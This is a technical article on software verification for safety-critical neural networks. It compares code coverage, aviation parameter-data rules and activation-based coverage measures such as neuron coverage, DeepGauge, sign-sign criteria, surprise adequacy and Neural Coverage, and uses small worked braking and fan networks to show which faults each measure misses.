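Cofer's claim that lines of code don't trace to requirements is slightly too strong. A line that multiplies inputs by weights traces to the requirement to carry out the network's arithmetic. Dmitriev and colleagues use this when they treat the trained network itself as a detailed software requirement from which programmers can write the code.

The code now traces to the network, but someone still has to connect the network to the system's purpose, such as spotting debris on a runway. Dmitriev and colleagues assume it is practically impossible to match the weights with specific functions. Their proposal works for Level D software because the aviation standard's objectives for detailed requirements do not apply at that level.

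*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) proposes tracing individual neurons to features, meaning the conditions under which each neuron becomes active, and drops MC/DC as a criterion for networks. These links could help engineers understand a network, and finding them may be easier than interpreting single weights, but they do not yet connect neurons to requirements. For example, a network may use a neuron that responds to wheels to recognise cars, lorries and bicycles. A test with a car would activate that neuron without checking whether the network recognises lorries or bicycles.

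Ashmore and Banks conclude that none of the conditions that make coverage work for traditional software hold for neural networks, which is too sweeping as a general claim about requirements. The braking and fan networks have complete requirements that fit in a sentence, and Cofer expects engineers to be able to show that some small networks with a few well-defined inputs have no unintended functions. Coverage still fails for these networks because the structure of their code is not closely linked to their behaviour.

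### Lookup tables and configuration data

The strongest objection is that code coverage has the same weakness for plenty of ordinary software. Suppose an engine controller reads the fuel flow from a table with 200 entries, one for each combination of 10 speeds and 20 altitudes. A single test can execute all the code that looks up a value and leave 199 entries unchecked. If an engineer has mistyped one of them, code coverage will not reveal it.

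This objection is correct, and it extends the argument beyond neural networks. Code coverage is uninformative for any program whose behaviour is determined mostly by its data, and neural networks are an extreme case. But the objection doesn't justify using coverage for networks, because the aviation standard doesn't rely on code coverage to check such tables. Its separate rules for parameter data cover them. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, removed the section on configuration files from its guidance because the standard now covers those files.

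*Annex A Table A-5 Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (EUROCAE/RTCA Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2022) explains the two main rules. The forum is an industry user group, and its papers are informative, not official policy. Under the first rule, which applies even at Level D, the file must have the structure laid down in the requirements and contain nothing extra, and developers must show that each element has the correct value and is consistent with the others. The second rule applies at Levels A, B and C, and requires developers to cover every element of the file during verification. The forum considers this "in some sense, equivalent" to structural coverage of code. One way to comply is to link each element to the tests that check it and to their results.

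These rules suit the fuel table well. Each entry has a correct value that an engineer can look up or calculate, and each affects only a small range of speeds and altitudes. It would therefore be sensible to write two hundred tests, one for each entry, although the developers would also need to check how the program handles values between entries.

The rules are much harder to apply to a network's weights. The network multiplies by every weight for almost every input, so one test could "cover" the whole weight file while checking very little, just as it does with the code. A weight also has no correct value of its own. In the fan network, h1 = ReLU(x1 − 50) enters the setting with a weight of 1. If an engineer changes the neuron to ReLU(2x1 − 100) and its output weight to 0.5, the setting stays the same for every input. Any ReLU neuron can be rescaled this way by any positive factor, so infinitely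 many sets of weights are equally correct. Developers can check that the file on the aircraft is identical to the one from training, but this only shows that the copy is accurate.

Engineers disagree about whether to apply the rules for parameter data to a network's weights. Dmitriev and colleagues decide against it because the standard would require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the parameter file. They consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for large networks. Valot and colleagues treat their helicopter network's weights as parameter data. That seems reasonable, but their evidence about accuracy comes from a test set, not from checking individual weights.

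### What code coverage still checks

A working system contains much ordinary code besides the network. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines a machine-learnt component to include the routines that prepare data for the network and process its outputs. Such code may convert units, fill in missing readings or reject an impossible result. If a program converts feet to metres only for one type of sensor, and no test uses that sensor, coverage shows that the conversion code never ran, as it would in any other program.

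Coverage is particularly useful for code that protects the system against the network's errors. In a collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer describes, the network and a backup planner each generate a manoeuvre, and separate software assesses both and selects one. The code that rejects the network's manoeuvre may never run in tests where the network performs well, and measuring coverage would show that it hadn't run. The demonstration included a deliberately defective network, which is a good way to exercise that code.

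The inference code also needs testing because it can contain ordinary bugs, such as a wrong array index or a missing layer. Cofer expects developers to verify it by traditional methods. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that a draft standard for machine learning in aviation keeps the existing software rules for this step. They add that developers must separately check that the network performs on the aircraft's computer as it did in training, and can do this only after integrating the network into the larger system.

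Full coverage of the inference code also leaves some coding faults undetected. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit-recognition network with a deliberately poor implementation of the formula that measures its error. The network reached 98 percent accuracy on validation images, and no image in the MNIST collection caused a numerical error. Their tool makes random changes to images and keeps those that produce new patterns of activations. It quickly found inputs that gave "not a number", the result a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as 0 divided by 0. The fault was in the code, but only rare values triggered it, so running the code on ordinary images did not reveal it.

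Developers who report coverage for a program that contains a neural network should give separate figures for the inference code and the rest of the code. Suppose a program has 100 statements of inference code and 1,900 other statements, and the tests run all the inference code and 1,700 of the other statements. The combined coverage is 90 percent. The 200 statements that were not run are a reason to write more tests for the surrounding code, but the first input alone may have brought the inference code to 100 percent.

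## Coverage of neurons and of the links between them

Testers can count parts of a neural network instead of lines of code. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies of this approach, the earliest from 2017. Most of the proposed measures adapt an older code coverage measure, replacing statements with neurons, conditions and decisions with links between neurons, and paths through a program with chains of neurons. All the proposed measures are forms of activation-based coverage, because a tool calculates them from the neurons' activations during the tests.

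The braking network is small enough to try them on. It should brake if the readings x1 and x2 differ by more than 1. Its hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1). Network A is correct, but Network B has one wrong weight and never brakes when x2 is larger than x1.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*. For a set of tests T, it is

NC(T) = |{n : a<sub>n</sub>(x) > t for at least one test x in T}| / |N|

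Here N is the set of neurons, a<sub>n</sub>(x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, t is the threshold, which the tester has to choose, and the bars mean "the number of". Each neuron is one item, and 100 percent means that every neuron has exceeded the threshold on at least one test. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* says "for all" tests, although the paper's text means at least one. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the correct version.

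The tests (3,1) and (1,1) achieved full code coverage of the braking program without revealing the fault in network B. At threshold 0 they cover only one of the two hidden neurons, because h2 is 0 on both. To cover the other, the tester has to add an input in which x2 is larger than x1, such as (1,3), and network B fails that test. This improves on code coverage, but finding the fault still depends a little on which input the tester happens to choose. The input (1,1.5) would also activate h2, but network B would pass, because the readings differ by only 0.5 and not braking is correct.

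Suppose training instead produces Network C, which has the right weights but the wrong bias, so it brakes only if h1 + h2 − 1.9 is above 0.

| Input (x1, x2) | Required | h1 | h2 | Network A | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | brake | 2 | 0 | 1, brakes | 0.1, brakes |
| (1,3) | brake | 0 | 2 | 1, brakes | 0.1, brakes |
| (1,1) | do not brake | 0 | 0 | −1, does not brake | −1.9, does not brake |
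| (2.5,1) | brake | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5, brakes | −0.4, does not brake |

The first three tests reach full neuron coverage, and network C passes them all. But the network fails at (2.5,1) and at every other input where the readings differ by more than 1 but no more than 1.9. If the readings are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, it fails on 15.4 percent of inputs. The error is in how active h1 must be before the vehicle brakes, and neuron coverage records only whether h1 was active.

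Raising the threshold doesn't help here, since any value below 2 gives the same result. In larger networks, raising it does change the coverage figure, sometimes greatly. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, ran the standard test images through LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network. Neuron coverage was 100 percent at threshold 0, 61.9 percent at 0.2 and 23.8 percent at 0.75. For ResNet20, which classifies small colour photographs, it was 99.2 percent at 0.5 and 14 percent at 0.75.

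No threshold above 0 is obviously right, because engineers can rescale a ReLU neuron without changing the network's output. If they scale h1 down by a factor of 10, its activation on (3,1) falls from 2 to 0.2, which no longer exceeds a threshold of 0.75. Pei and colleagues rescale each layer's activations to between 0 and 1, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the most active neuron in a layer then always scores 1, however weakly it responds.

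A threshold of 0 avoids the problem of scale but is very easy to satisfy. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) reached 100 percent coverage on LeNet-1 with two inputs, because most inputs activated all of its neurons. They then found many more inputs that the network probably got wrong, judging by its disagreement with similar networks.

### Ranges and rankings of activations

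A natural response to network C is to require several different activations from each neuron. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data. They then define several measures, three of which are based on this range.

| Measure | One item | A test covers the item if |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) | one of k equal sections of a neuron's training range | the activation falls in that section |
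| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | one end of a neuron's training range | the activation lies beyond that end |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | the upper end of a neuron's training range | the activation lies above it |
| Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) | one neuron | the neuron is among the k most active in its layer |

If U is the number of neurons that some test pushes above their training range, and L the number that some test pushes below it, the formulas are:

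KMNC = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

NBC = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC = U / |N|

TKNC = (neurons that have ranked in the top k of their layer) / |N|

Suppose that h1 and h2 ranged from 0 to 10 in training. With k = 10, each section is 1 wide, and full k-multisection coverage requires a test in which h1 is between 1 and 2. A test with h1 = 1.5 would expose the fault in network C, but one with h1 = 1.95 would not. With k = 100, the section from 1.5 to 1.6 lies entirely within the range where network C fails, so any test set with full coverage exposes the fault.

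Full coverage requires at least 198 tests for a network with two hidden neurons, because each neuron has 99 sections above the lowest and no test can activate both neurons. A tester who worked from the requirement would need only a few tests, with differences just below and just above 1.

Dividing each neuron's range into more sections doesn't ensure that tests find the fault in the fan network, whose setting is too high when both temperature sensors are above 50. A tester can take h1 through its whole range while the second sensor stays at 40, and then do the same for h2 while the first sensor stays at 40. These tests give full k-multisection coverage for any k, and the network passes all of them. They miss the fault because the measure treats each neuron separately, while the fault appears only when h1 and h2 are both active.

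The choice of k also limits the coverage a test set can reach. Each test puts a neuron in at most one section, so full coverage takes at least k tests. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through two large image classifiers with k = 10,000, so coverage could not exceed 50 percent. Coverage was 13.5 percent for VGG-19 and 22.8 percent for ResNet-50. With k = 1,000, the same photographs gave 32.2 and 43 percent.

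Full boundary coverage requires tests that push every neuron beyond both ends of its training range. Ordinary test sets fall far short of this. Usman and colleagues found boundary coverage of 0.6 to 5.6 percent for five networks, and took this as a sign that the test data were distributed much like the training data.

A low figure may therefore be appropriate for a test set meant to represent normal use. Ma and colleagues are right that faults can exist outside the training range, and boundary coverage could prompt a tester to look for unusual inputs. But some of those inputs will lie outside the operational design domain (ODD), so 100 percent is a strange target. The tester can also widen the range before measuring coverage. Widening it by one standard deviation cut strong activation coverage of the digit-recognition network LeNet-4 from 13.5 to 0.7 percent.

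Top-k coverage depends on how neurons rank by activity within a layer, so it needs no training range. With k = 1, covering the braking network takes one test in which h1 is the more active neuron and another in which h2 is. This again leads to an input like (1,3). With k = 2, any single test covers both neurons, because the layer has only two.

Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of most active neurons across all layers. Nobody knows how many patterns are possible in a large network, so the count can't be converted to a percentage. On ResNet-50, the 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns even with k = 1, so the count reflects little more than the number of photographs. On LeNet-1, by contrast, 10,000 digits produced only 76 patterns.

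### One neuron's effect on the next layer

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, carry MC/DC, which checks each condition's effect on its decision, over to neurons. A neuron plays the part of a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. One item is a pair consisting of a condition neuron and a decision neuron, and it takes two tests to cover it:

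coverage = (pairs that some two tests cover) / (all pairs)

Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change between the tests. A neuron has a sign change if its total before ReLU goes from negative to positive or back, so that the neuron switches on or off. It has a value change if its activation shifts by an amount the tester considers significant. This gives four criteria, all of which require that the other neurons in the condition neuron's layer do not switch on or off.

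| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron | Two tests that cover the link from h1 to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | switches | switches | (1,1) and (3,1) |
| Value-sign (VS) | changes value only | switches | (1.8,1) and (3,1) |
| Sign-value (SV) | switches | changes value only | (1,1) and (1.8,1) |
| Value-value (VV) | changes value only | changes value only | (3,1) and (5,1) |

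In the last column, a neuron with a total of 0 counts as off, and any shift of at least 0.5 counts as a value change. The mirror-image tests (1,1.8), (1,3) and (1,5) do the same for h2. Seven tests therefore achieve 100 percent on all four criteria for the links into the output, and network C passes all seven. In the tests, the largest difference at which the network must not brake is 0.8 and the smallest at which it must brake is 2, so they don't reveal that C starts braking at 1.9 instead of 1.

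The tester must choose what counts as a significant change of value. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's total to grow at least twofold for sign-value coverage and fivefold for value-value coverage, and they admit that these choices were experimental. They also allow a group of neurons to replace a single one, which gives the tester another choice.

Sign-sign coverage is the closest to MC/DC, but it doesn't establish that the condition neuron had an independent effect, as Sun and colleagues' own example shows. The decision neuron's total is 2p − 7q + r, where p, q and r are the activations of the three neurons before it. In the first test, p is 0.4 and the others are 0, so the total is 0.8. In the second, q is 2 and the others are 0, so the total is −14.

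They count the link from p as covered because p and the decision neuron both switched off while q and r did not switch. But it was the rise in q that switched the decision neuron off. If p alone had changed, the total would have fallen only to 0, which their definition still counts as on. In ordinary MC/DC, a condition is either true or false, so holding the others fixed leaves nothing else to vary, whereas a neuron that stays on can still change by any amount.

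The treatment of 0 also matters for simpler measures. Sun and colleagues count a neuron with a total of exactly 0 as active, whereas Pei and colleagues require its activation to exceed the threshold. The single test (1,1) gives the braking network full neuron coverage under the first rule but covers neither hidden neuron under the second, where the tester has to find a different test, such as (1,3). Testers who report neuron coverage should therefore state the rule as well as the threshold.

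There are many more links than neurons. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons but 12,500 links between neighbouring hidden layers. Ordinary test data leave most of these links uncovered. Usman and colleagues measured sign-sign coverage ranging from 5.8 percent for LeNet-1 to 44.2 percent for LeNet-4, even though they counted groups of neurons to keep the numbers manageable.

Sun and colleagues construct the missing tests. For a given input, they record whether each neuron is on or off. As long as this pattern holds, the network is a linear formula, so linear programming can search for the nearest second input that makes the required change. On ten small digit-recognition networks, this raised sign-sign coverage to between 86.7 and 100 percent. For large networks, they use a faster search that may miss a suitable pair of inputs.

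Exposing the fault in the fan network requires two neurons in the same layer to be on together, but none of the four criteria requires this. Sekhon and Fleming propose a criterion that does. For every group of three neurons, two from one layer and one from the next, the tests must produce all four combinations of on and off in each pair. For the fan network, this means including a test with both h1 and h2 on, such as (70,70), and any such test exposes the fault.

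This criterion is much harder to satisfy than neuron coverage. Sekhon and Fleming generated 550 inputs for each of three digit-recognition networks. On average, the inputs reached 98.5 percent neuron coverage but only 31 percent coverage under this criterion. The largest network, LeNet-5, has 268 neurons and 651,720 such groups of three. Network C still passes, because whether neurons are on or off does not indicate the value at which the vehicle should brake.

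### Paths through the neurons that matter

Covering combinations of neurons treats all neurons as equally important, although many have little effect on a particular answer. Neuron path coverage therefore counts only the neurons that contribute most. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) finds them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the winning class and works backwards, dividing the whole score among the neurons in each layer according to their contributions. In each layer, *NPC* selects the neurons with the largest positive shares until their total exceeds a chosen fraction α of the score. These critical neurons from all layers form the input's critical decision path.

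Xie and colleagues extract a path for every training example. They sort the paths of each predicted class into clusters and merge each cluster into one typical path, keeping the neurons that appear in more than a chosen fraction β of its members. For a new test, they compare its path, layer by layer, with each typical path of the class that the network predicts:

similarity = (neurons in both paths) / (neurons in either path)

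They divide the scale from 0 to 1 into m equal buckets. One item is a bucket for one layer of one typical path, so the structure-based version of the measure (SNPC) is

SNPC = (buckets reached) / (classes × clusters per class × layers × m)

An activation-based version (ANPC) has the same denominator but different buckets. From the training examples in the cluster, it selects the one whose path is most similar to the test's, then measures the distance between the two inputs' activations along the typical path. The buckets divide the range of distances up to a limit U.

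Full coverage requires tests that produce every degree of similarity, or every distance up to U, at every layer of every typical path. One of Xie and colleagues' experiments, with 10 digits, four clusters for each digit and m = 200, has 8,000 items to cover at each layer. The tester has to set α, β, the number of clusters and m, plus U for the activation-based version. Xie and colleagues choose α, β and the number of clusters by experiment, looking for small sets of neurons that strongly affect the answer.

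In network A, only h1 contributes to braking on (3,1), and only h2 on (1,3). Two clusters for "brake" would therefore separate the two halves of the requirement, which code coverage could not do. But the clusters come from the training data, so cases missing from that data can also be missing from the list of things to cover. If the engineers collected only examples with x1 at least as large as x2, no typical path for "brake" includes h2. The test (1,3) then has a similarity of 0 to the only typical path in the hidden layer, and the formula as printed has no bucket for exactly 0.

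The structure-based version also fails to reveal the error in Network C. The network gives the same answer for (1.8,1), where it is right, and (2.5,1), where it is wrong, and the same neurons are on for both inputs. The activation-based version could distinguish the two inputs, but only if its buckets were narrow enough, as with k-multisection coverage.

Most of these measures suit networks with clearly separated layers, such as image classifiers. Odena and Goodfellow objected in 2018 that the MC/DC-inspired criteria did not obviously extend to attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of its input. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, depend on attention. Guo and colleagues list only one coverage measure designed for transformers, which applies the k-multisection idea to neurons in the attention layers and ignores words that matter little. They also note that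 researchers have rarely applied coverage to models that generate text or images.

### Targets that no test can reach

Some items are impossible to cover. In the braking network, no input activates both hidden neurons, because x1 and x2 can't each be the larger reading. Tests can therefore produce only three of the four combinations of on and off, so a measure that counts combinations can't exceed 75 percent. Sekhon and Fleming's measure can't exceed two thirds, because each hidden neuron can show all its combinations with the output, but the two hidden neurons can't show all theirs with each other.

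Boundary coverage also contains impossible items, because ReLU never gives a negative activation. If a neuron was off for any training example, its lowest training activation is 0, and no test can go below that. If this is true of every neuron, boundary coverage is at most 50 percent. In neuron path coverage, a layer with 10 neurons allows only 32 different similarities above 0, so at least 168 of 200 buckets must stay empty.

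Simple arithmetic shows which targets are impossible in these small cases, but in a large network a tester usually sees only which targets no test has covered yet. Usman and colleagues ran 7,386 simulated runway images through TinyTaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line. Almost a third of its neurons never became active, and the coverage figure doesn't show whether some other image would activate them. Pei and colleagues found some neurons in the later layers of their image networks so hard to activate that they left those layers out when they timed how long their tool took to reach 100 percent coverage.

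A target can also be impossible to cover because the network has a fault. In network B, h2 can only push the output further below 0, so no two tests can show h2 switching the brake on while h1 stays off. In network A, the tests (1,1) and (1,3) show this. A tester who asked why the link from h2 was impossible to cover might find the faulty weight. But the braking network has only two such links, and investigating thousands of them this way would be hard.

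Aviation engineers have a set procedure for explaining unexecuted code, but nothing comparable for an inactive neuron. Usman and colleagues suggest that developers could use coverage to find neurons to remove, but this could be dangerous if the tests have a gap. The tests (3,1) and (1,1) never activate h2, but if h2 were removed from network A, the vehicle would not brake when x2 is much larger, the same failure as in network B.

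### Does a neuron stand for a rule?

A statement in a program usually has a definite purpose, so if it has never run, nobody has tested whether it serves that purpose. Neuron coverage has the same meaning only if neurons also have definite purposes. Citing earlier work, Pei and colleagues claim that each neuron tends to extract a specific feature independently, and so to learn different rules from the others. In a footnote, however, they concede that a neuron can't always be matched to a particular object or property.

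Pei and colleagues draw their evidence from LeNet-5, where they compared 100 pairs of images showing the same digit with 100 pairs showing different digits. Each image activated about 84 of the network's 268 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 45.9. Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a good estimate of how many rules the tests have exercised.

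The experiment shows that activations depend on what is in the image, as expected for a network that has to tell digits apart. But this is weak evidence that each neuron stands for a rule. In a hypothetical network, neuron p responds to faces and cars, and neuron q responds to dogs and cars. Pictures of the same kind activate exactly the same neurons, and pictures of different kinds have fewer in common, as in LeNet-5. Yet no neuron stands for "car", and a test set of one face and one dog reaches full neuron coverage without including a car.

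Pei and colleagues' main illustration has the same difficulty. They imagine a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, has one neuron for "nose" and another for "red", and mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. Ordinary tests would probably miss this error because red noses are rare. Tests that achieve full neuron coverage could miss it too, because a red car activates the "red" neuron and an ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron.

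Xie and colleagues' experiments show more clearly how far behaviour depends on particular neurons. They set the activations of each input's critical neurons to zero and checked whether the predicted class changed. Across five networks, it changed for 95.8 to 100 percent of inputs. When they set all the other neurons to zero instead, it changed for at most 12.5 percent of inputs, and in four of the networks for about 2 percent or less. The critical neurons made up between 13 and 41 percent of each layer on average, so the prediction for any one input depends mostly on a minority of neurons.

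Networks differ greatly in how evenly their decisions depend on the neurons in that minority. Xie and colleagues also silenced only the most relevant fifth of the critical neurons. This changed 97.9 percent of the predictions in one network for classifying small photographs, but only 9.1 percent in another network for the same task, even though silencing all the critical neurons had changed every prediction there. The second network evidently spreads its decisions over many neurons, so treating each one as a separate rule would be misleading.

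Groups of neurons seem to be a more promising unit of coverage. The critical paths of two inputs from the same class were 48 to 67 percent similar on average, compared with 23 to 39 percent for inputs from different classes. When Xie and colleagues divided each class into clusters, paths from different clusters of the same class were only 26 to 38 percent similar, about as different as paths from separate classes. This suggests that a network can reach the same answer in several ways, which testers might want to cover separately. However, each cluster may not correspond to a rule that an engineer would recognise.

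The assumption could well hold for some networks or neurons, but neuron coverage would still have the weakness seen in network C. Both hidden neurons in C have a single, plain meaning. h1 is the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, and h2 is the amount by which x2 exceeds x1. An engineer who knew this could find the fault by reading the output neuron's bias, which is −1.9 where the requirement implies −1. The tests (3,1), (1,3) and (1,1) would still give full neuron coverage without revealing the fault.

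## Coverage from the distribution of activations

The fault in the fan network appears only when both hidden neurons are active, so a measure that checks one neuron at a time can miss it. Some measures therefore treat all of a layer's activations on one input as a single point, in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Testers can compare the tests' points with those of the training data, or calculate how widely the tests' points are spread.

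### Surprise adequacy

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018), Kim, Feldt and Yoo score each test input by how far its activation trace, the list of activations the input produces, is from the traces of the training data. They call this score surprise adequacy. In their view, a good test set ranges from inputs much like the training data to inputs quite different from it.

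The likelihood-based form (LSA) estimates how common similar traces were in training. It places a small bell-shaped curve on every training trace and averages the curves:

f(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(a(x) − a(x<sub>i</sub>))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

Here a(x) is the trace of the test x, a(x<sub>i</sub>) is the trace of the i-th of n training inputs, and K is the bell-shaped curve. f is high and surprise is low when many training traces lie close to a(x). For a classifier, the formula uses only the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as the test.

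Suppose the fan network was trained on the readings (70,40), (40,70) and (40,40), which give the traces (20,0), (0,20) and (0,0). If the curves have a standard deviation of 5, a test at (70,40) has an LSA of 6.2. The test at (70,70), which exposes the fault, has the trace (20,20) and an LSA of 13.5.

The distance-based form (DSA) works only for networks that choose between classes. It takes two steps. The first is to find the nearest training trace that the network puts in the same class as the test, and measure the distance to it (dist<sub>a</sub>). The second is to measure the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class (dist<sub>b</sub>). The score is the ratio:

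DSA(x) = dist<sub>a</sub> / dist<sub>b</sub>

For example, network C, which brakes too late, might have been trained on (4,1), where it brakes, and (1,1), where it doesn't. Their traces are (3,0) and (0,0). On the test (2.5,1), the trace is (1.5,0) and the network wrongly fails to brake. The nearest training trace with the same answer is (0,0), at a distance of 1.5. The nearest trace to (0,0) with the other answer is (3,0), at a distance of 3, so the DSA is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

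Surprise gives some indication of how difficult an input is. When Kim, Feldt and Yoo sorted test images by surprise, the network was less accurate on the more surprising ones. They also used surprise to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network get them wrong. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance-based surprise scored 0.97 to 0.99 for a digit-recognition network, and 0.72 to 0.93 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

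Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, repeated the experiment on 100 separately trained copies of a digit network. On average, the distance-based form scored 0.97 and the likelihood-based form 0.92. For images with more realistic damage, such as altered contrast, the averages were 0.84 and 0.78.

However, the result can depend heavily on which layer the tester uses. For one kind of attack on the digit network, Kim, Feldt and Yoo obtained a likelihood-based score of 0.996 from one layer and 0.38 from the last hidden layer, where the adversarial examples were less surprising than ordinary test images. Chance in training also affects the result. Across the 100 copies, which had the same layout and training data, the likelihood-based score for adversarial examples ranged from 0.88 to 0.96.

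The distance-based form is also slow because the tool must compare every test with every training trace. For 10,000 test images and 60,000 training images, that is 600 million comparisons. Weiss and colleagues cut the time on a laptop from 4 minutes 44 seconds to 13 seconds with better code, but training sets can be far larger.

*Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020) describes a form that needs less computation, based on the Mahalanobis distance. The tool calculates the centre and spread of the training traces once, then measures each test's distance from the centre relative to that spread. If a single neuron's training activations have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 16 has a distance of 3. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this distance, which is an advantage over plain distance. But a single centre describes the training data poorly if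 they form several separate clusters.

### Surprise coverage

Surprise adequacy scores one input at a time. To score a whole test set, Kim, Feldt and Yoo divide the scale from 0 to an upper limit U into n equal buckets:

surprise coverage = (buckets that contain at least one test's score) / n

The limit U is necessary because surprise has no maximum value. A photograph of a traffic sign may have a very high surprise score for a network that recognises animals, but it is hardly a useful test. Kim, Feldt and Yoo chose the limits by hand. For the likelihood-based form, U was 2,000 for the digit network, 100 for the CIFAR-10 network and 5 for a network that steers a car. The choice affects the measured coverage. If every test scores below 1,000, coverage can't exceed 50 percent with U = 2,000, but it could reach 100 percent with U = 1,000.

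As with k-multisection coverage, filling 1,000 buckets takes at least 1,000 tests. In the experiment, 10,000 ordinary test images of digits reached 29.5 percent coverage with the likelihood-based form and 46 percent with the distance-based form. Surprise coverage is more sensitive than neuron coverage to unusual inputs. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised its two figures to 62 and 72.3 percent, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7 to 45.5 percent.

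A bucket records only how surprising a test was, so tests that are surprising in different ways can fill the same one. The input (5.5,1) gives the braking network the trace (4.5,0). The nearest training trace with the same answer is (3,0), 1.5 away, so the DSA is again 0.5. Network C brakes correctly on this input, yet it fills the same bucket as (2.5,1), where the network fails. The fan network handles (89,40) correctly, but that input has an LSA of 13.4 and, with buckets 1 wide, would fill the same bucket as (70,70). Full surprise coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that the tests include (2.5,1) or (70,70), the inputs that expose the faults.

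*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues, 2025) compared the distance-based surprise coverage of test sets with the share of mutants they detected in larger networks. The study used 129 mutants of three image classifiers and found a correlation of only 0.25, which also suggests caution about using this coverage to judge test sets.

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, found a strong relationship between surprise coverage and the share of faults that a test set detects, but its shape varied widely between networks and was usually far from linear. They therefore fit a separate curve for each network, using test sets drawn from its training data. With these curves, the distance-based form of surprise coverage predicted fault detection fairly well, with a typical error of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the likelihood-based form did not predict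 it accurately. A tester who knows only that surprise coverage is 60 percent can't tell how many faults the tests would find.

### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage (NLC) in 2023 as a measure that needs no buckets or thresholds. They first set out eight requirements for coverage of neural networks:

- It should describe a neuron's continuous output precisely, without cutting it into "active" and "inactive".
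- It should preferably take account of correlations between neurons, since neurons in a layer work together.
- It should analyse how a layer's outputs are distributed.
- It should consider density, because common behaviour produces crowded regions and rare behaviour sparse ones.
- It should be able to use knowledge from the training data.
- A computer should be able to calculate it with matrices, which graphics processors handle quickly.
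- It should be cheap to update when new tests arrive.
- It should preferably have no settings for the tester to choose.

NLC starts from variance, the average squared distance of a neuron's output from its mean. For a neuron with output o, where E means the average over the tests,

variance = E[(o − E[o])<sup>2</sup>]

For two neurons with outputs o<sub>1</sub> and o<sub>2</sub>, the covariance is

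covariance = E[(o<sub>1</sub> − E[o<sub>1</sub>])(o<sub>2</sub> − E[o<sub>2</sub>])]

This is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The covariance matrix of a layer with m neurons is an m-by-m table, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. NLC is the average absolute value of the table's entries, added up over all layers:

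NLC of a layer = (sum of the absolute values of all entries) / m<sup>2</sup>

NLC = sum of the layers' values

NLC has no maximum, and a higher value is supposed to mean a more varied and thorough test set. The fan network's hidden layer has two neurons, so its table has four entries.

| Tests | Variance of each neuron | Covariance | NLC of hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (70,40), (40,70), (40,40) | 88.9 | −44.4 | 66.7 |
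| The same three and (70,70) | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Only the fourth test exposes the fault, but it lowers the hidden layer's NLC by a quarter. The first three tests never activate both neurons together, and the covariance of −44.4 reflects this gap. NLC uses absolute values, so the gap raises the score and filling it lowers the score. If the output neuron counts as another layer, the total still rises because that neuron's variance increases from 88.9 to 200.

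### What a coverage measure has to do

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC doesn't qualify as a coverage measure. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also helped to invent surprise adequacy, so they are reviewing a competitor, but much of their case is arithmetic that anyone can check. They say that a coverage measure needs three properties:

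- Adding tests must never lower it. If test set Y contains every test in X, then Y's coverage must be at least as high as X's.
- The order of the tests must not matter.
- It must have a known maximum, so that testers can set a target and know when to stop.

Statement coverage and neuron coverage have all three properties because each counts items on a fixed list, and an item stays covered once a test has covered it. Surprise coverage has them only because its definition divides the scale into buckets and sets a limit.

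The counterexample for the first property uses a single neuron. Two tests give it activations of +10 and −10 (a neuron without ReLU can have negative activations). The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5. The larger test set includes every test in the smaller one, so its coverage shouldn't be lower.

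Yuan and colleagues noticed this problem, so they update NLC only when a new test raises it. However, the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the tool discards the other two tests and NLC stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, they give an NLC of 25, and the next two tests raise it to 62.5. In the fan network's hidden layer, the rule would discard (70,70) if it came last.

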